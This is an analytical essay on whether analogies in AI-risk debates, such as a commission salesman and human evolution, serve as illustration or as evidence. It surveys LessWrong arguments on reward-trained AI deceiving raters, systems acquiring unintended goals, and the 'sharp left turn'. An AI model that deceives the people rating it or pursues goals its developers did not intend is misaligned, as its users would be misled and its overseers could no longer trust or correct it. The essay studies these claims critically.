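# Motte-and-bailey shifts between illustration and evidence in AI analogies

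## Illustration, evidence and the motte-and-bailey charge

An analogy compares two things or systems and points out how they are alike. Analogies are common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. Writers compare the training of an AI system to human evolution, a young AI to a lion cub, a language model to a parrot, and the spread of AI through the economy to the spread of electricity. Some of these comparisons only explain an idea, while others give a reason to believe something about AI. The same comparison often seems to do either, depending on who is asking. People on each side accuse the other of exploiting this by using a comparison to persuade and then, when somebody objects, denying that it was ever an argument. The usual name for this accusation is "motte and bailey", after a kind of medieval castle.

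Suppose a town meeting is discussing whether the local hospital should buy an AI system that answers patients' questions. Anna explains that the developers train such systems by asking people to rate the answers and rewarding the system for high ratings. "If you pay a salesman on commission," she says, "he learns to tell customers whatever closes the sale. So this thing is going to lie to patients." The audience agrees with her. Ben objects that a salesman lies because he wants the money, and a program doesn't need money. Anna replies that he is taking her too literally, and that the salesman was only an illustration of how a reward can miss its purpose. Ben accepts this and sits down.

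Anna's "so" is hard to reconcile with her reply, because an illustration doesn't justify conclusions about what a hospital's software will do. But she may just have worded her point badly, as people often do. To judge fairly whether she cheated, we need to know what a comparison can do, when it counts as evidence, and what exactly the accusation is.

### Four jobs for one salesman

Somebody who has never thought about how developers train an AI system may not see that a high rating and a true answer are different things. Comparing the system to a man who sells cars on commission makes the difference obvious. Read as an illustration, the comparison explains an idea but adds no reason to believe that the idea is true of AI, and it can explain the idea well even if the idea is false.

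A lying salesman can also show that something is possible. If Ben had claimed that no learner could come to deceive the people it has to please, one such salesman would refute him, however rare they are. A claim that something can happen with AI needs no more support than this, provided that Ben's objection was about learners in general. If his point was about machines, a human example doesn't refute it.

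Anna's own conclusion, that the system is going to lie to patients, was stronger. It is a claim about what will probably happen, so to support it she needs the evidential reading, on which the salesman example gives us reason to think the claim about AI is more probable.

The remaining job of an analogy is to test a form of reasoning by applying it to a case where it plainly fails. This is a parity argument, and it doesn't require AI to resemble the other case. Suppose a councillor answers Anna that no AI system has caused a disaster in a hospital like theirs, so none will. She could reply that an engineer in 1900 might have said the same about airliners. If the reply works, it refutes the councillor's reasoning and leaves his conclusion unsupported, though the hospital may still be quite safe.

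Other divisions are possible. Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI analogies, lists three purposes, and philosophers draw the lines less sharply. Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), distinguishes a heuristic role, in which an analogy helps people find and formulate ideas, from a justificatory role, in which it supports a conclusion, but adds that the two are not entirely separable. Wolfgang Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* similarly distinguishes conceptual from predictive analogies.

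Analogies that do support a conclusion vary greatly in how strongly they support it. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from a model made of water pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and he concluded only that the idea was "not unreasonable". Bartha also describes a level of support between possible and probable, at which an analogy may show that a hypothesis is worth investigating without giving it any particular degree of probability. Darwin himself said that the analogy with domestic breeding gave natural selection only a very slight probability. He used it to get the hypothesis considered and then asked how many facts the hypothesis could explain.

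Much argument about AI belongs at this stage. A comparison that gets people to consider a worry is useful, but it doesn't show that the worry will probably come true. A speaker can shift from using the comparison to raise the worry to using it as evidence that the worry is likely, without changing a word.

Listeners can also treat an illustration as evidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, people who line up two systems carry features over from the familiar one to the new one as candidate inferences, which they must then evaluate. A listener who compares the hospital's program to a salesman may conclude that the program is greedy, though Anna never said so. A speaker can therefore be right that she meant an analogy only as an illustration, even if her audience took it as more than that. That may be a reason to choose analogies carefully, but it doesn't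 by itself show that anyone made a motte-and-bailey shift.

### When one likeness supports another

In Bartha's basic form of an argument by analogy, the premises are that a source (the salesman) resembles a target (the AI system) in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or something similar. Good and bad arguments fit this form equally well, and Bartha concludes that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid inferences of this kind.

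Counting likenesses is not enough to establish that an analogy supports a conclusion. Bartha borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" among line segments are both reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent line segments.

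In Models and Analogies in Science (1966), Mary Hesse set three conditions for an argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable likenesses. Within the source, those likenesses must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over. And there must be no known difference between source and target in the properties essential to that connection. Physicists' analogy between heat conduction and fluid flow came to fail the third condition. Hesse held that it became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, has no fixed total quantity, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

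Bartha thinks that all of these conditions are partly right but too strict. Mathematicians reason well from analogies that involve nothing observable. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they did the fluid. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction. Which differences are essential depends on what one wants to infer. Rectangles and boxes differ in many basic ways, but the square has the greatest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and that is a decent reason to guess that the cube has the greatest volume of all boxes with a given surface area.

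Bartha's own account keeps two requirements. First, the source must have a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the known likenesses and the further feature. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and so no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference between the two things compared, and it matters only if the inference depends on the feature that differs.

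The strength of Ben's objection depends on why Anna thinks salesmen lie. If she thinks they lie because they love money, her inference fails for a program that has no use for money. But she might instead think they lie because commissions reinforce whatever closes sales, and lies sometimes close sales because the customer can't always detect them. This explanation doesn't depend on greed, so it could also apply to the program. High ratings reinforce whatever pleases the raters, and a rater without medical training can't always tell a pleasing falsehood from a correct answer. Ben would do better to respond to this version of the argument by asking whether the developers check the answers before they reward them.

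A closer resemblance doesn't always make an analogy stronger. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer, but Bartha notes that the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold works against life. A critic who lists fifteen differences between AI and a salesman, or an advocate who lists fifteen similarities, still has to say which of them are relevant to lying.

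### What counts as evidence

The likelihood ratio can measure how much support a comparison provides for a claim. It is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In *Likelihood ratio*, the LessWrong contributor So8res gives the example of a murder committed with a knife. If Professor Plum were the killer, there is a 25% chance he would have used a knife, and if Mrs. White were, a 5% chance, so the knife favours Plum over White by a ratio of 5. An observation is evidence for a claim if the ratio is above 1, evidence against it if the ratio is below 1, and no evidence either way if the ratio is 1.

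Anna's general claim is that AI systems that learn from ratings usually learn to mislead. Ruth gives this a 20% chance. She then reads a survey which finds that most sales teams on commission mislead their customers (the survey and all the numbers here are invented). Ruth suspects that unchecked rewards may lead both people and programs to deceive, so she thinks this survey result is 60% probable if Anna is right about AI and 30% probable if Anna is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, so her odds double from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, and her probability rises from 20% to about 33%. Ben attributes the sales teams' deception to greed. He thinks the result is 60% probable whether or not Anna is right, so his ratio is 1 and the survey doesn't change his opinion of AI.

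These numbers depend on Bartha's prior association. The ratio rises above 1 only to the extent that a listener thinks the same connection may hold in both cases, so people who disagree about the connection will disagree about the ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* allows for this by using a separate measure of support for each person wherever people don't agree on the likelihoods.

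Not everyone accepts likelihood ratios as an account of evidence. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) rejects this account, and *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's worry that the same ratio may represent different strengths of evidence in different applications. For sorting analogies, though, the ratio only has to distinguish some evidence from none.

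A more awkward problem is that analogies seldom tell people anything new. Everyone at the meeting already knew about salesmen. In the standard Bayesian picture, as Bartha explains, a fact that a person already knows can't raise the probability of anything, because the person's current opinions take account of it. He describes some ways around this. An analogy can help set the starting probability of a new hypothesis, or people can revise their starting probabilities without any fixed rule. Researchers can also make new observations of the source, as physicists do with laboratory stand-ins for black holes, although it is controversial whether those observations are evidence about real black holes. Anna may only have reminded her audience of something they hadn't connected with AI. That can be a good reason to think again, but then it is hard for an observer to tell whether a comparison changed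 people's minds as evidence or just as a vivid picture.

The same fact can be evidence for one reasonable listener and not for another. Suppose a court has convicted a salesman of lying to customers to earn his commission. Tom starts out 90% sure that no learner, human or machine, can come to deceive the people it has to please. If he is right, such a conviction has a probability of, say, 1%, to allow for a mistaken court. If he is wrong, such a case will probably surface eventually, with a probability of perhaps 90%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90, which raises Tom's confidence that such deception is possible from 10% to about 91%. Ruth never doubted that it was possible, but wants to know whether AI systems usually end up this way. With millions of salesmen in the world, she expects to hear of at least one conviction whatever the answer, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and the conviction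 doesn't change her view.

Suppose Tom agrees with Ruth that, if such deception is possible at all, there is a 20% chance that AI systems which learn from ratings usually practise it. Ruth, who hasn't yet seen the survey, stays at 20%. Tom goes from 2% (20% of 10%) to about 18%. Showing only that the deception is possible has therefore made the claim that these systems usually practise it nine times more probable for him. But it can't take him above Ruth's 20%, and moving either of them past that would require something else.

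So a speaker accused of shifting hasn't contradicted herself by telling Tom that the salesman is evidence and telling Ruth that he only shows what can happen.

### The castle

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the accusation in 2005 in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, as part of a collection of rhetorical manoeuvres. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, surrounded by land, the bailey, which was enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. The tower was dark and dank, so nobody chose to live there. The owner lived off the land, withdrew to the tower when attackers pressed hard, and returned when they gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the position people want to hold but can't defend well, and the motte is the dull, safe position they retreat to.

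Shackel's targets were postmodernists. He accuses Michel Foucault, for instance, of redefining "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Foucault's claims about truth and power are startling if "truth" has its ordinary meaning, but they become rather mundane remarks about institutions under the new definition. Shackel argues that Foucault can retreat to the mundane reading when criticized.

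The blogger Scott Alexander brought the term to a much wider public. *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes how somebody makes a bold claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, insists that this was the meaning all along, and returns to the bold claim when the argument is over. In one of his examples, from the AI debate, some people predict a "singularity" with certainty and, when pressed, define it as a time when technology is too different to imagine. The rest of the time they use the word for an intelligence explosion, a very specific scenario that needs a lot more evidence.

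As the term spread, people began to speak of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, which Shackel thought was a mistake. In a 2014 post on the blog Practical Ethics, he pointed out that a fallacy is an invalid argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of propositions and so not an argument. The fallacy occurs when someone offers reasons for the motte as if they were reasons for the bailey, most crudely by arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey".

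This distinction affects who can be criticised. One can't accuse two people of a single fallacy by combining things that each said separately. But when both declare their adherence to the same doctrine, Shackel wants to be able to criticise believers who advance the bailey under the cover of others who defend the motte.

Analogies fit this scheme imperfectly. An analogy isn't a doctrine, and the people who use it may agree on little else. One person may compare AI training to paying commission because she expects disaster, and another because he wants funding for a study. Neither is committed to the other's conclusion, so it's fairer to start from the individual speaker. Shackel also says that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" to it, but this doesn't hold for analogies. If Anna turns out to have shifted, that discredits her use of the salesman analogy but leaves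 open whether AI systems mislead patients.

### The test for a shift

The charge of shifting holds if a speaker draws the stronger conclusion from an analogy when nobody challenges it, retreats to the weaker one when challenged, and then returns to the stronger one without new support.

Anna has drawn her conclusion and retreated from it, but nothing so far shows that she went back to it. If she uses the salesman again in another town the following week and still concludes that the system is going to lie to patients, the charge holds. If she instead says there that such systems might mislead patients and should be tested, she has changed her mind, or at least her claim, which is a good response to criticism. If she returns to the strong conclusion with a new study of hospital chatbots that supports it, the salesman really can be an illustration.

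If a colleague of Anna's draws the strong conclusion the next week, the two disagree, unless evidence shows that they share a position and are dividing the labour. Anna is also not responsible for admirers who repeat her comparison without her qualifications (hedge drift).

Openly using an analogy in two roles is also not a motte-and-bailey shift, though it is easy to mistake for one. A speaker may say from the start that the salesman shows what can happen, and that she thinks it likely because of experiments on existing systems. If a critic attacks the salesman as weak evidence and she answers that he was there to show a possibility, she is repeating what she said before. Someone who claims that a comparison provides modest evidence, and sticks to that claim, isn't shifting either.

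The return to the stronger claim is the hardest part to document, because it takes a dated record of what somebody said before and after a challenge. Where that record is missing, the right verdict is that nobody has shown a shift, which is weaker than saying that there was none. It helps to look at what the speaker wants done. If Anna only wants the hospital to run some tests, a possibility is enough for her and she has no reason to leave the motte. If she wants it to reject the system outright, she probably needs the likelihood. (A small chance of a grave harm might justify rejection too, but then she should make that argument.)

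Critics also confuse illustration with evidence. Some find an inaccuracy in the comparison and conclude that the claim about AI has lost its support, even though the support never depended on that part of the comparison. Others treat a comparison that the speaker offered only as an explanation as if it were her proof, and then fault it for proving nothing.

Both are closely related to what Alexander calls weak-manning, attacking a real but unrepresentative version of the opposing view. His Slate Star Codex post describes it as the mirror image of the motte and bailey. A weak-manner replaces an opponent's position with one that is easier to attack, while someone who retreats to the motte replaces their own with one that is easier to defend. People who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely: Ben says that Anna is hiding in the motte, and Anna says that Ben is attacking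 a figure of speech. Alexander's advice is to give up the disputed word and state the actual proposition. At the town meeting, Anna and Ben could drop the salesman analogy and argue instead about, for example, what share of the system's answers would mislead patients, given the checks that its developers make before they reward it.

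## Human evolution and the goals of trained AI

Natural selection tends to increase inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Selection for fitness shaped human brains over millions of years, yet hardly anyone today tries to have as many descendants as possible. People want good food, sex, friendship and music, and many use contraception. Some writers on AI risk warn that if selecting for fitness didn't produce creatures that want fitness, training an AI for some goal may not produce an AI that wants that goal.

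Critics have accused people who compare human evolution to AI training of shifting between illustration and evidence, roughly as Anna seemed to do with her salesman. The accusation is easier to check here than in most disputes, because much of the argument happened in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

### From fruit to ice cream

An ape that enjoys sweet fruit eats better than one that doesn't, and so tends to leave more offspring. Over many generations, a taste for sweetness spreads. The ape doesn't need to want offspring or know that eating helps it have them. In a forest where sweet things are nearly always nourishing, an ape that likes sweetness behaves much like one that is trying to spread its genes, and an observer would struggle to tell them apart.

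The difference shows when the environment changes. Humans learned to make ice cream and condoms, and eventually worked out what genetic fitness is. They could then, in principle, have started eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, but understanding fitness didn't make them want it.

Developers train most current AI systems by gradient descent. A program measures how badly the system does on some examples (the loss), adjusts each of the system's internal numbers slightly in whichever direction would reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Like natural selection, the procedure keeps whatever scores well, regardless of why. A system might score well because it has the goals its developers intended, or it might have other goals that happened to go along with high scores during training. In the second case, the developers might not notice until circumstances changed.

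An obvious objection is that evolution isn't a person and has no goals. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical LessWrong post from January 2026, raises this objection and also shows how to get around it. If we treat reproductive success as the measure used in selection, like the loss in AI training, the argument no longer requires evolution to have goals.

A bigger problem is the "may" in the conclusion, which can cover three different claims. The weakest is that a training process can produce a system that doesn't want what the process selected for. Humans are enough to show this, if natural selection counts as a training process. A stronger claim is that this will probably happen with AI systems that developers build using roughly current methods. Evolution supports that claim only if humans failed to want fitness for a reason that probably applies to AI too, which is what Bartha requires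 of analogies in general. The strongest claim is that failure is nearly certain. For that to follow, all the differences between natural selection and a team of engineers would have to matter very little, including the engineers' ability to foresee the problem.

### Which conclusion each writer draws

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He posts on LessWrong as So8res, whose murder example explained likelihood ratios in the previous section. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI system will at some point be able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour to break down at the same moment. His "central analogy" is that optimizing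 apes for genetic fitness didn't produce humans who pursue it.

Soares makes a strong claim that this is likely, not just possible. He writes that the desirable properties people saw beforehand "predictably fail to generalize with the capabilities", and in a footnote he calls the chance that advanced AI kills us "very large". But he stops short of certainty, granting that humans can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training methods, and so have a better chance than natural selection did.

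Soares also has an argument that could be right even if the evolution analogy is worthless. He argues that many different kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons work everywhere. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. He sees nothing similarly strong pulling a system's objectives towards the ones its developers prefer, so he expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good intentions do. But when he discusses how suddenly AI might overtake everything else, he returns to evolution and treats it as data. He calls it "the one real example of intelligence being developed", and says it produced a species that flies faster and higher than any other animal and carries more cargo. A commenter asked whether raising a child wouldn't count as a second example.

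Soares used the comparison again in October 2023, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expected trained minds to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways". Humans, similarly, ended up with elaborate tastes, such as liking ice cream when it's frozen but not when it has melted, rather than wanting whatever food they think will serve their fitness. He is describing what he expects to happen "by default", so this too is a claim about likelihood.

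In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evolution analogy appears in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Of these three texts, the book comes closest to claiming near certainty. Neither its title nor the chapter's is hedged, and critics have read the analogy as the book's main reason for thinking that alignment by gradient descent will fail. But titles are blunter than arguments, and the book has other arguments and parables (a later section covers the parables).

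The weaker reading comes from other people. In the comments under the 2023 post, a critic asked why anybody still uses the example. A defender answered that people first used it to make the simple point that heavy selection for success at some thing X "doesn't necessarily produce thing-X-wanters". The defender thought this was obviously true, but that some people need an example to accept it. This claims only a possibility, so it's much weaker than anything Soares had written. But the defender isn't Soares, and didn't retreat to this claim either. In the same comment, the defender calls the comparison an excellent analogy with "a bunch of predictive power", to be used carefully and sparingly. The defender is openly using the analogy in two roles, which isn't a shift, as the previous section explained.

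Another commenter separated two uses of the example. The first is a direct argument that humans are misaligned with evolution, and therefore AIs will be misaligned with their objectives. The second is an "intuition pump" that helps people notice risky features of AI training, which they can then examine without thinking about evolution. The commenter thought the direct argument isn't great on its own and guessed that most people, "incl Nate", mean the intuition pump. That guess is doubtful in Soares's case, since he wrote "predictably". Someone else in the thread defended using the example as evidence, arguing that humans are the only human-level agents we know of and natural selection is the only process known to have made them.

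The bold predictions in this thread's post and the modest claims in the replies below it come from several people who disagree about what the analogy is for. Together they look like a motte and bailey to anyone who reads the thread as one person's work.

### "My empirical evidence"

The evidential reading is most explicit in a piece of fiction, Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, published on LessWrong in 2024. Its two characters are Doomimir, a pessimist who thinks current approaches to aligning AI are almost certain to fail, and Simplicia, an optimist. When Simplicia asks for the empirical evidence Doomimir has promised, hoping for evidence about AI, he cites the evolution of human intelligence.

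Doomimir answers that evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing an inner general intelligence, and that AI developers seem to be following the same path. He admits that gradient descent differs from natural selection but doesn't think the differences affect his conclusion that history will repeat itself.

Simplicia objects that developers routinely and successfully train systems for very specific tasks. Doomimir then claims to have disproved what he calls the naive mirroring expectation, the idea that a system trained on a reward will come to pursue that reward. She immediately agrees that this idea is silly. Exasperated, he says that optimization can find surprising solutions, and she adds that they surprise a designer who hasn't thought carefully about what the optimization rewards. By this point he is defending a claim they both believe, which is much weaker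 than "almost certain to fail".

By the end, Doomimir again puts the probability that the methods Simplicia admires will succeed at almost zero. He gets there by adding a new premise, that a future we could survive might require the AI's goals to hit an extremely small target, as small as one possibility in about 10<sup>30</sup> (100 bits of information). Simplicia replies that the target may be easier to hit than that. Doomimir's move would be a textbook motte and bailey if he had only repeated the point about evolution, but his near certainty now depends on the size of the target, which we can learn little about from evolution.

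Davis made Doomimir up, so it would be unfair to hold this against any real pessimist. A LessWrong reader who liked the dialogue and shares much of Doomimir's outlook found the portrayal a bit unfair.

### What the technical objections damage

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), argues against a more specific version of the comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. In the version he rejects, an automated search such as gradient descent will do the real design work, as evolution did for the brain. The search will find an algorithm that its makers don't understand, and that algorithm will then be intelligent without further help from the search.

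Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have written every well-known learning algorithm so far. In the comparison he prefers, the genome corresponds to the program code, a human's learning during life to training, and an adult to the trained system. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution.

If Byrnes is right, this weakens forecasts about how AGI will come about. It weakens the claim about goals much less, because he expects "very difficult inner alignment problems" on either route, meaning difficulty getting the trained system to want what its developers intended. He says he has no idea which route would be safer. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, also considers evolution a poor analogy for AGI but still ends up "mostly pessimistic". Anyone who cites either piece as a reason to worry less is mistaking an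 objection to the analogy for an objection to the conclusion.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mostly about the sudden jump in ability. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while natural selection adjusts the species' genes once. Nearly everything a brain learned used to be lost when the person died, until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one ten-thousandth survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He argues that human abilities jumped because culture removed this bottleneck, and that AI development has no similar bottleneck to remove, because developers don't use a billion times more computation on short-lived inner learners than on the main training run and then throw the results away.

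Pope applies the same thinking to goals. Soares's story is about a system that behaves well in training and badly in a new setting. But a person who likes ice cream learned to like it by eating it in the modern world, with a brain that started learning at birth, not one trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. For Pope, ancestral and modern humans are separate "training runs", so comparing them tells us little about how one trained system will behave after its release.

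This is a serious objection to the likelihood claim because it challenges the causal connection that claim relies on, but it doesn't affect the possibility claim. Pope accepts that a near-total mismatch between fitness and human values happened, and thinks it was easy to predict from the way evolution works. He explains why he expects AI training to avoid such a mismatch.

Pope also says that people shouldn't use evolution even as an "illustrative example" of a mechanism that might cause a sharp left turn. He compares evolution to an imaginary car company, run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. Other car makers, he argues, can learn nothing from it. His objection is fair if evolution is meant to show how a jump in ability would happen, because it would teach people the wrong mechanism. But the objection doesn't rule out using evolution to illustrate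 the simpler point that being selected for something is different from wanting it.

The step from Pope's premises to optimism is also open to challenge. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post, who didn't find the evolution analogy useful either, replaced blind selection with an intelligent designer. In the commenter's version, a demigod called Ev designs the human brain, hoping for high genetic fitness. She gives it a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar, tests it on the savannah, then leaves humanity alone for 100,000 years. She would hardly have foreseen astrology, video games or people who take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Humans in this story learn during their lives as Pope describes, but the results still surprise their designer. Unlike Ev, AI developers can keep checking and retraining their systems,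 but the commenter thinks that AIs will eventually act on their own for long periods anyway.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises the further objection that evolution shapes only genomes, whereas AI training produces the finished system. It argues that no genome could reliably make an adult want something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment. If the task was impossible, evolution's failure is very weak evidence that developers, who adjust the "brain" directly, will fail too. It might show that developers would fail if they could choose only the architecture and a few settings before training, but they are not limited in that way.

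Soares's account supports the critics here. His apes couldn't reason about fitness at all, so selection had no concept of fitness to attach a desire to, but a language model can discuss honesty at length before anyone trains it to be honest. The commenter who defended AI's progress in the 2023 thread pointed to constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and a model uses them to guide its own training. The commenter argued that if this works, the models must understand concepts such as freedom, and called the expected reply, "It understands but it doesn't care!", part of a "bizarre motte-and-bailey".

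That charge doesn't apply to Soares. His 2022 post had already said that a model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way, and he explained that he was listing such things in advance so that he could refer back to them. The evolution analogy was always about what a model wants. But he admits that, on his view, most of the early warning is evidence people have already seen, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it's too late to matter.

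### Dogs, chickens and babies

Animal breeding, which people have practiced for thousands of years, is a more familiar example of shaping a mind by selection than natural selection is. Davis's Simplicia points out that breeders set out to get loyal dogs and meaty livestock, and got them. She would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness to remain approximately friendly even as they became smarter than us. Breeders choose what to reward, as AI developers do, but developers have far more control because they can correct a system on billions of individual examples, while a breeder has to wait for a suitable animal to be born.

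Doomimir offers two counterexamples. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects responded by eating larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia answers that these results surprise only people who haven't thought about what they are rewarding, since a hen can outperform her neighbours by laying more eggs or by bullying them into laying fewer.

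Selective breeding weakens the claim of near certainty most, because selection sometimes produced roughly what the breeders wanted. It also weakens the likelihood claim, by showing that the answer depends on which past cases we count (the reference class). The chickens strengthen the possibility claim because they are another example of it. However, none of these animals is more intelligent than its breeders, so we can't learn from dogs whether good behaviour would survive the kind of leap that Soares fears.

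There is also some doubt about whether human evolution was a failure. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection works on the gene as a unit of heredity rather than as a stretch of DNA. If selection favoured extra copies of the molecule, animals could easily fill their cells with duplicates of their genome, but they don't. Selection favours the spread of traits, and most people want a future with many people who resemble them. If people uploaded their minds to computers and abandoned DNA, as in Doomimir's example, the result would therefore be less clearly a failure than he thinks, as long as their traits survived.

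The post adds, more speculatively, that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because our other interests led to industrial civilisation. A commenter rejected this claim as impossible to measure and preferred to look at births. People have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. Whether that counts as aligned or misaligned is partly a matter of interpretation. But the commenter would probably call an AI misaligned if it had the same relation to its training signal, and an AI that cared about its users only as much as we care about our genetic fitness would not be very reassuring.

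### One failure in one trial

If all these objections fail and human evolution is one full trial of the kind of process that AI developers use, we can estimate how much a single failure should change the view of someone who has no other information.

Call the failure rate of such processes *p*. Someone with no idea what *p* is might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. She then expects the first trial to fail with probability 1/2. After *s* failures in *n* trials, a standard result gives the probability that the next trial fails:

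(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With one failure in one trial, the probability that the next attempt fails is 2/3. The evidence has doubled the odds she gives to failure, from 1:1 to 2:1. This is real support for the likelihood claim, but she would still expect one attempt in three to succeed.

Even partly successful objections reduce this probability. If Pope and the others persuade her that human evolution is worth only a fifth of a relevant trial, then *s* and *n* are both 0.2, and the probability is 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.55. If she also counts dog breeding as a fifth of a trial that went well, *n* rises to 0.4 while *s* stays at 0.2, and the probability returns to exactly 1/2.

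Both 2/3 and 0.55 are far from certainty. She would need 18 full failures in a row to reach 95% this way. Under the uniform prior, a single full failure raises the chance that such processes nearly always fail (*p* above 95%) from 5% to just under 10%.

The result depends heavily on the prior, and there is no special reason to choose the uniform one. Suppose someone initially expects a 10% chance of failure (a beta prior with parameters 1 and 9). Counting human evolution as a full trial raises that to about 18%, and counting it as a fifth of a trial raises it to about 12%. Someone else might start at 95% because of an argument like Soares's well. Evolution would raise that figure a little, but most of the confidence would still come from the other argument. So a person can reasonably be nearly certain that AI training will go wrong, but human evolution can't be what justifies that certainty.

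### When there is better evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* has a good example of how direct evidence makes an analogy redundant. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so it's reasonable to guess the next one will too. But it would be absurd to conclude from the same premise that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million casualties, because there is evidence about that war in particular. Even poor evidence of this kind outweighs anything we can learn from wars in general. The post suggests that in 2005, a broad comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. Since then, researchers have trained many AI systems and watched how they behave in situations unlike their training.

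Suppose researchers run 100 fully relevant tests on AI systems and 20 of them reveal unwanted goals (the figures are invented). Starting from the uniform prior used above, the probability of failure next time is 21/102, or 20.6%. Adding human evolution as a fifth of a trial raises it to 20.7%. The test results don't refute the analogy, but they make its effect on the estimate too small to be worth arguing about.

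Evolution matters again as evidence if the tests are less relevant. Soares thinks that systems before the sharp left turn are like apes before they could reason about fitness, so their good behaviour tells us little about how they will behave after it. If each test therefore counts for only a hundredth of a trial, the 100 tests add up to one trial, and the probability of failure is 40% without counting evolution and about 44% with it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether present systems are a guide to much more capable ones. The argument that only natural selection has produced human-level minds bears on this question, but it gets weaker as AI systems become more capable. The commenter who made it in 2023 allowed that AI might reach that level "pretty soon".

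Pope proposes a way to make progress on this without appealing to evolution. He lists eight techniques for aligning AI systems and eleven recent advances in their capabilities, and predicts that none of the advances would catastrophically interfere with any of the techniques. Anyone can pick an advance and a technique and test the prediction. The advances are fairly ordinary improvements in training, so a successful prediction wouldn't settle what happens in a sharp left turn, but a failed one would count against Pope's view. Direct evidence can also be worrying, as with the AI incidents of 2026.

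One commenter on Soares's posts thought the evolution analogy adds nothing for anyone who knows even a little about deep learning. Another, writing under the 2022 post, noted that any solution to alignment will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution. Someone who predicts that a particular proposal will fail therefore has to show that the difference it relies on doesn't help, and the human example alone can't show that.

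### Having it both ways

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the January 2026 post, also makes the accusation that opened this section. It accepts the possibility claim but says that evolution can't support much more than that, though people seem to want it to. It then considers the defence that the analogy is useful for explaining AI even if it isn't evidence, and replies that people want to "have it both ways". It says they present the comparison as an accurate tool for thinking about AI training, so that they never have to attach a warning to it, but treat it as just an evocative metaphor wherever it turns out to be inaccurate.

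According to the post, either the analogy holds well enough to prove the stronger conclusion, or any understanding people get from it is an illusion. But an analogy can explain one idea correctly and mislead about another. The evolution story does this if it correctly shows the difference between selecting and wanting but misrepresents the mechanism of learning. An analogy can also provide a little evidence without proving anything, which is what 0.55 represents.

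A commenter replied that it was unfair to speak of "the evolution argument" because the real argument is abstract. If you optimize a complicated system until its loss is low, you still don't know how it achieves this, so you can't confidently predict what it will do in new situations unless you study it further. In the commenter's view, evolution is evidence for this argument, and perhaps the central example, but it isn't the only evidence.

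This position is consistent, and someone who holds it isn't retreating, since it gives evolution a modest evidential role from the start. But its conclusion is that we don't know what the system will do, while Soares concludes that it will probably do something terrible. Reaching his conclusion requires a further premise, such as Doomimir's tiny target or Soares's missing well, and that premise needs its own defence.

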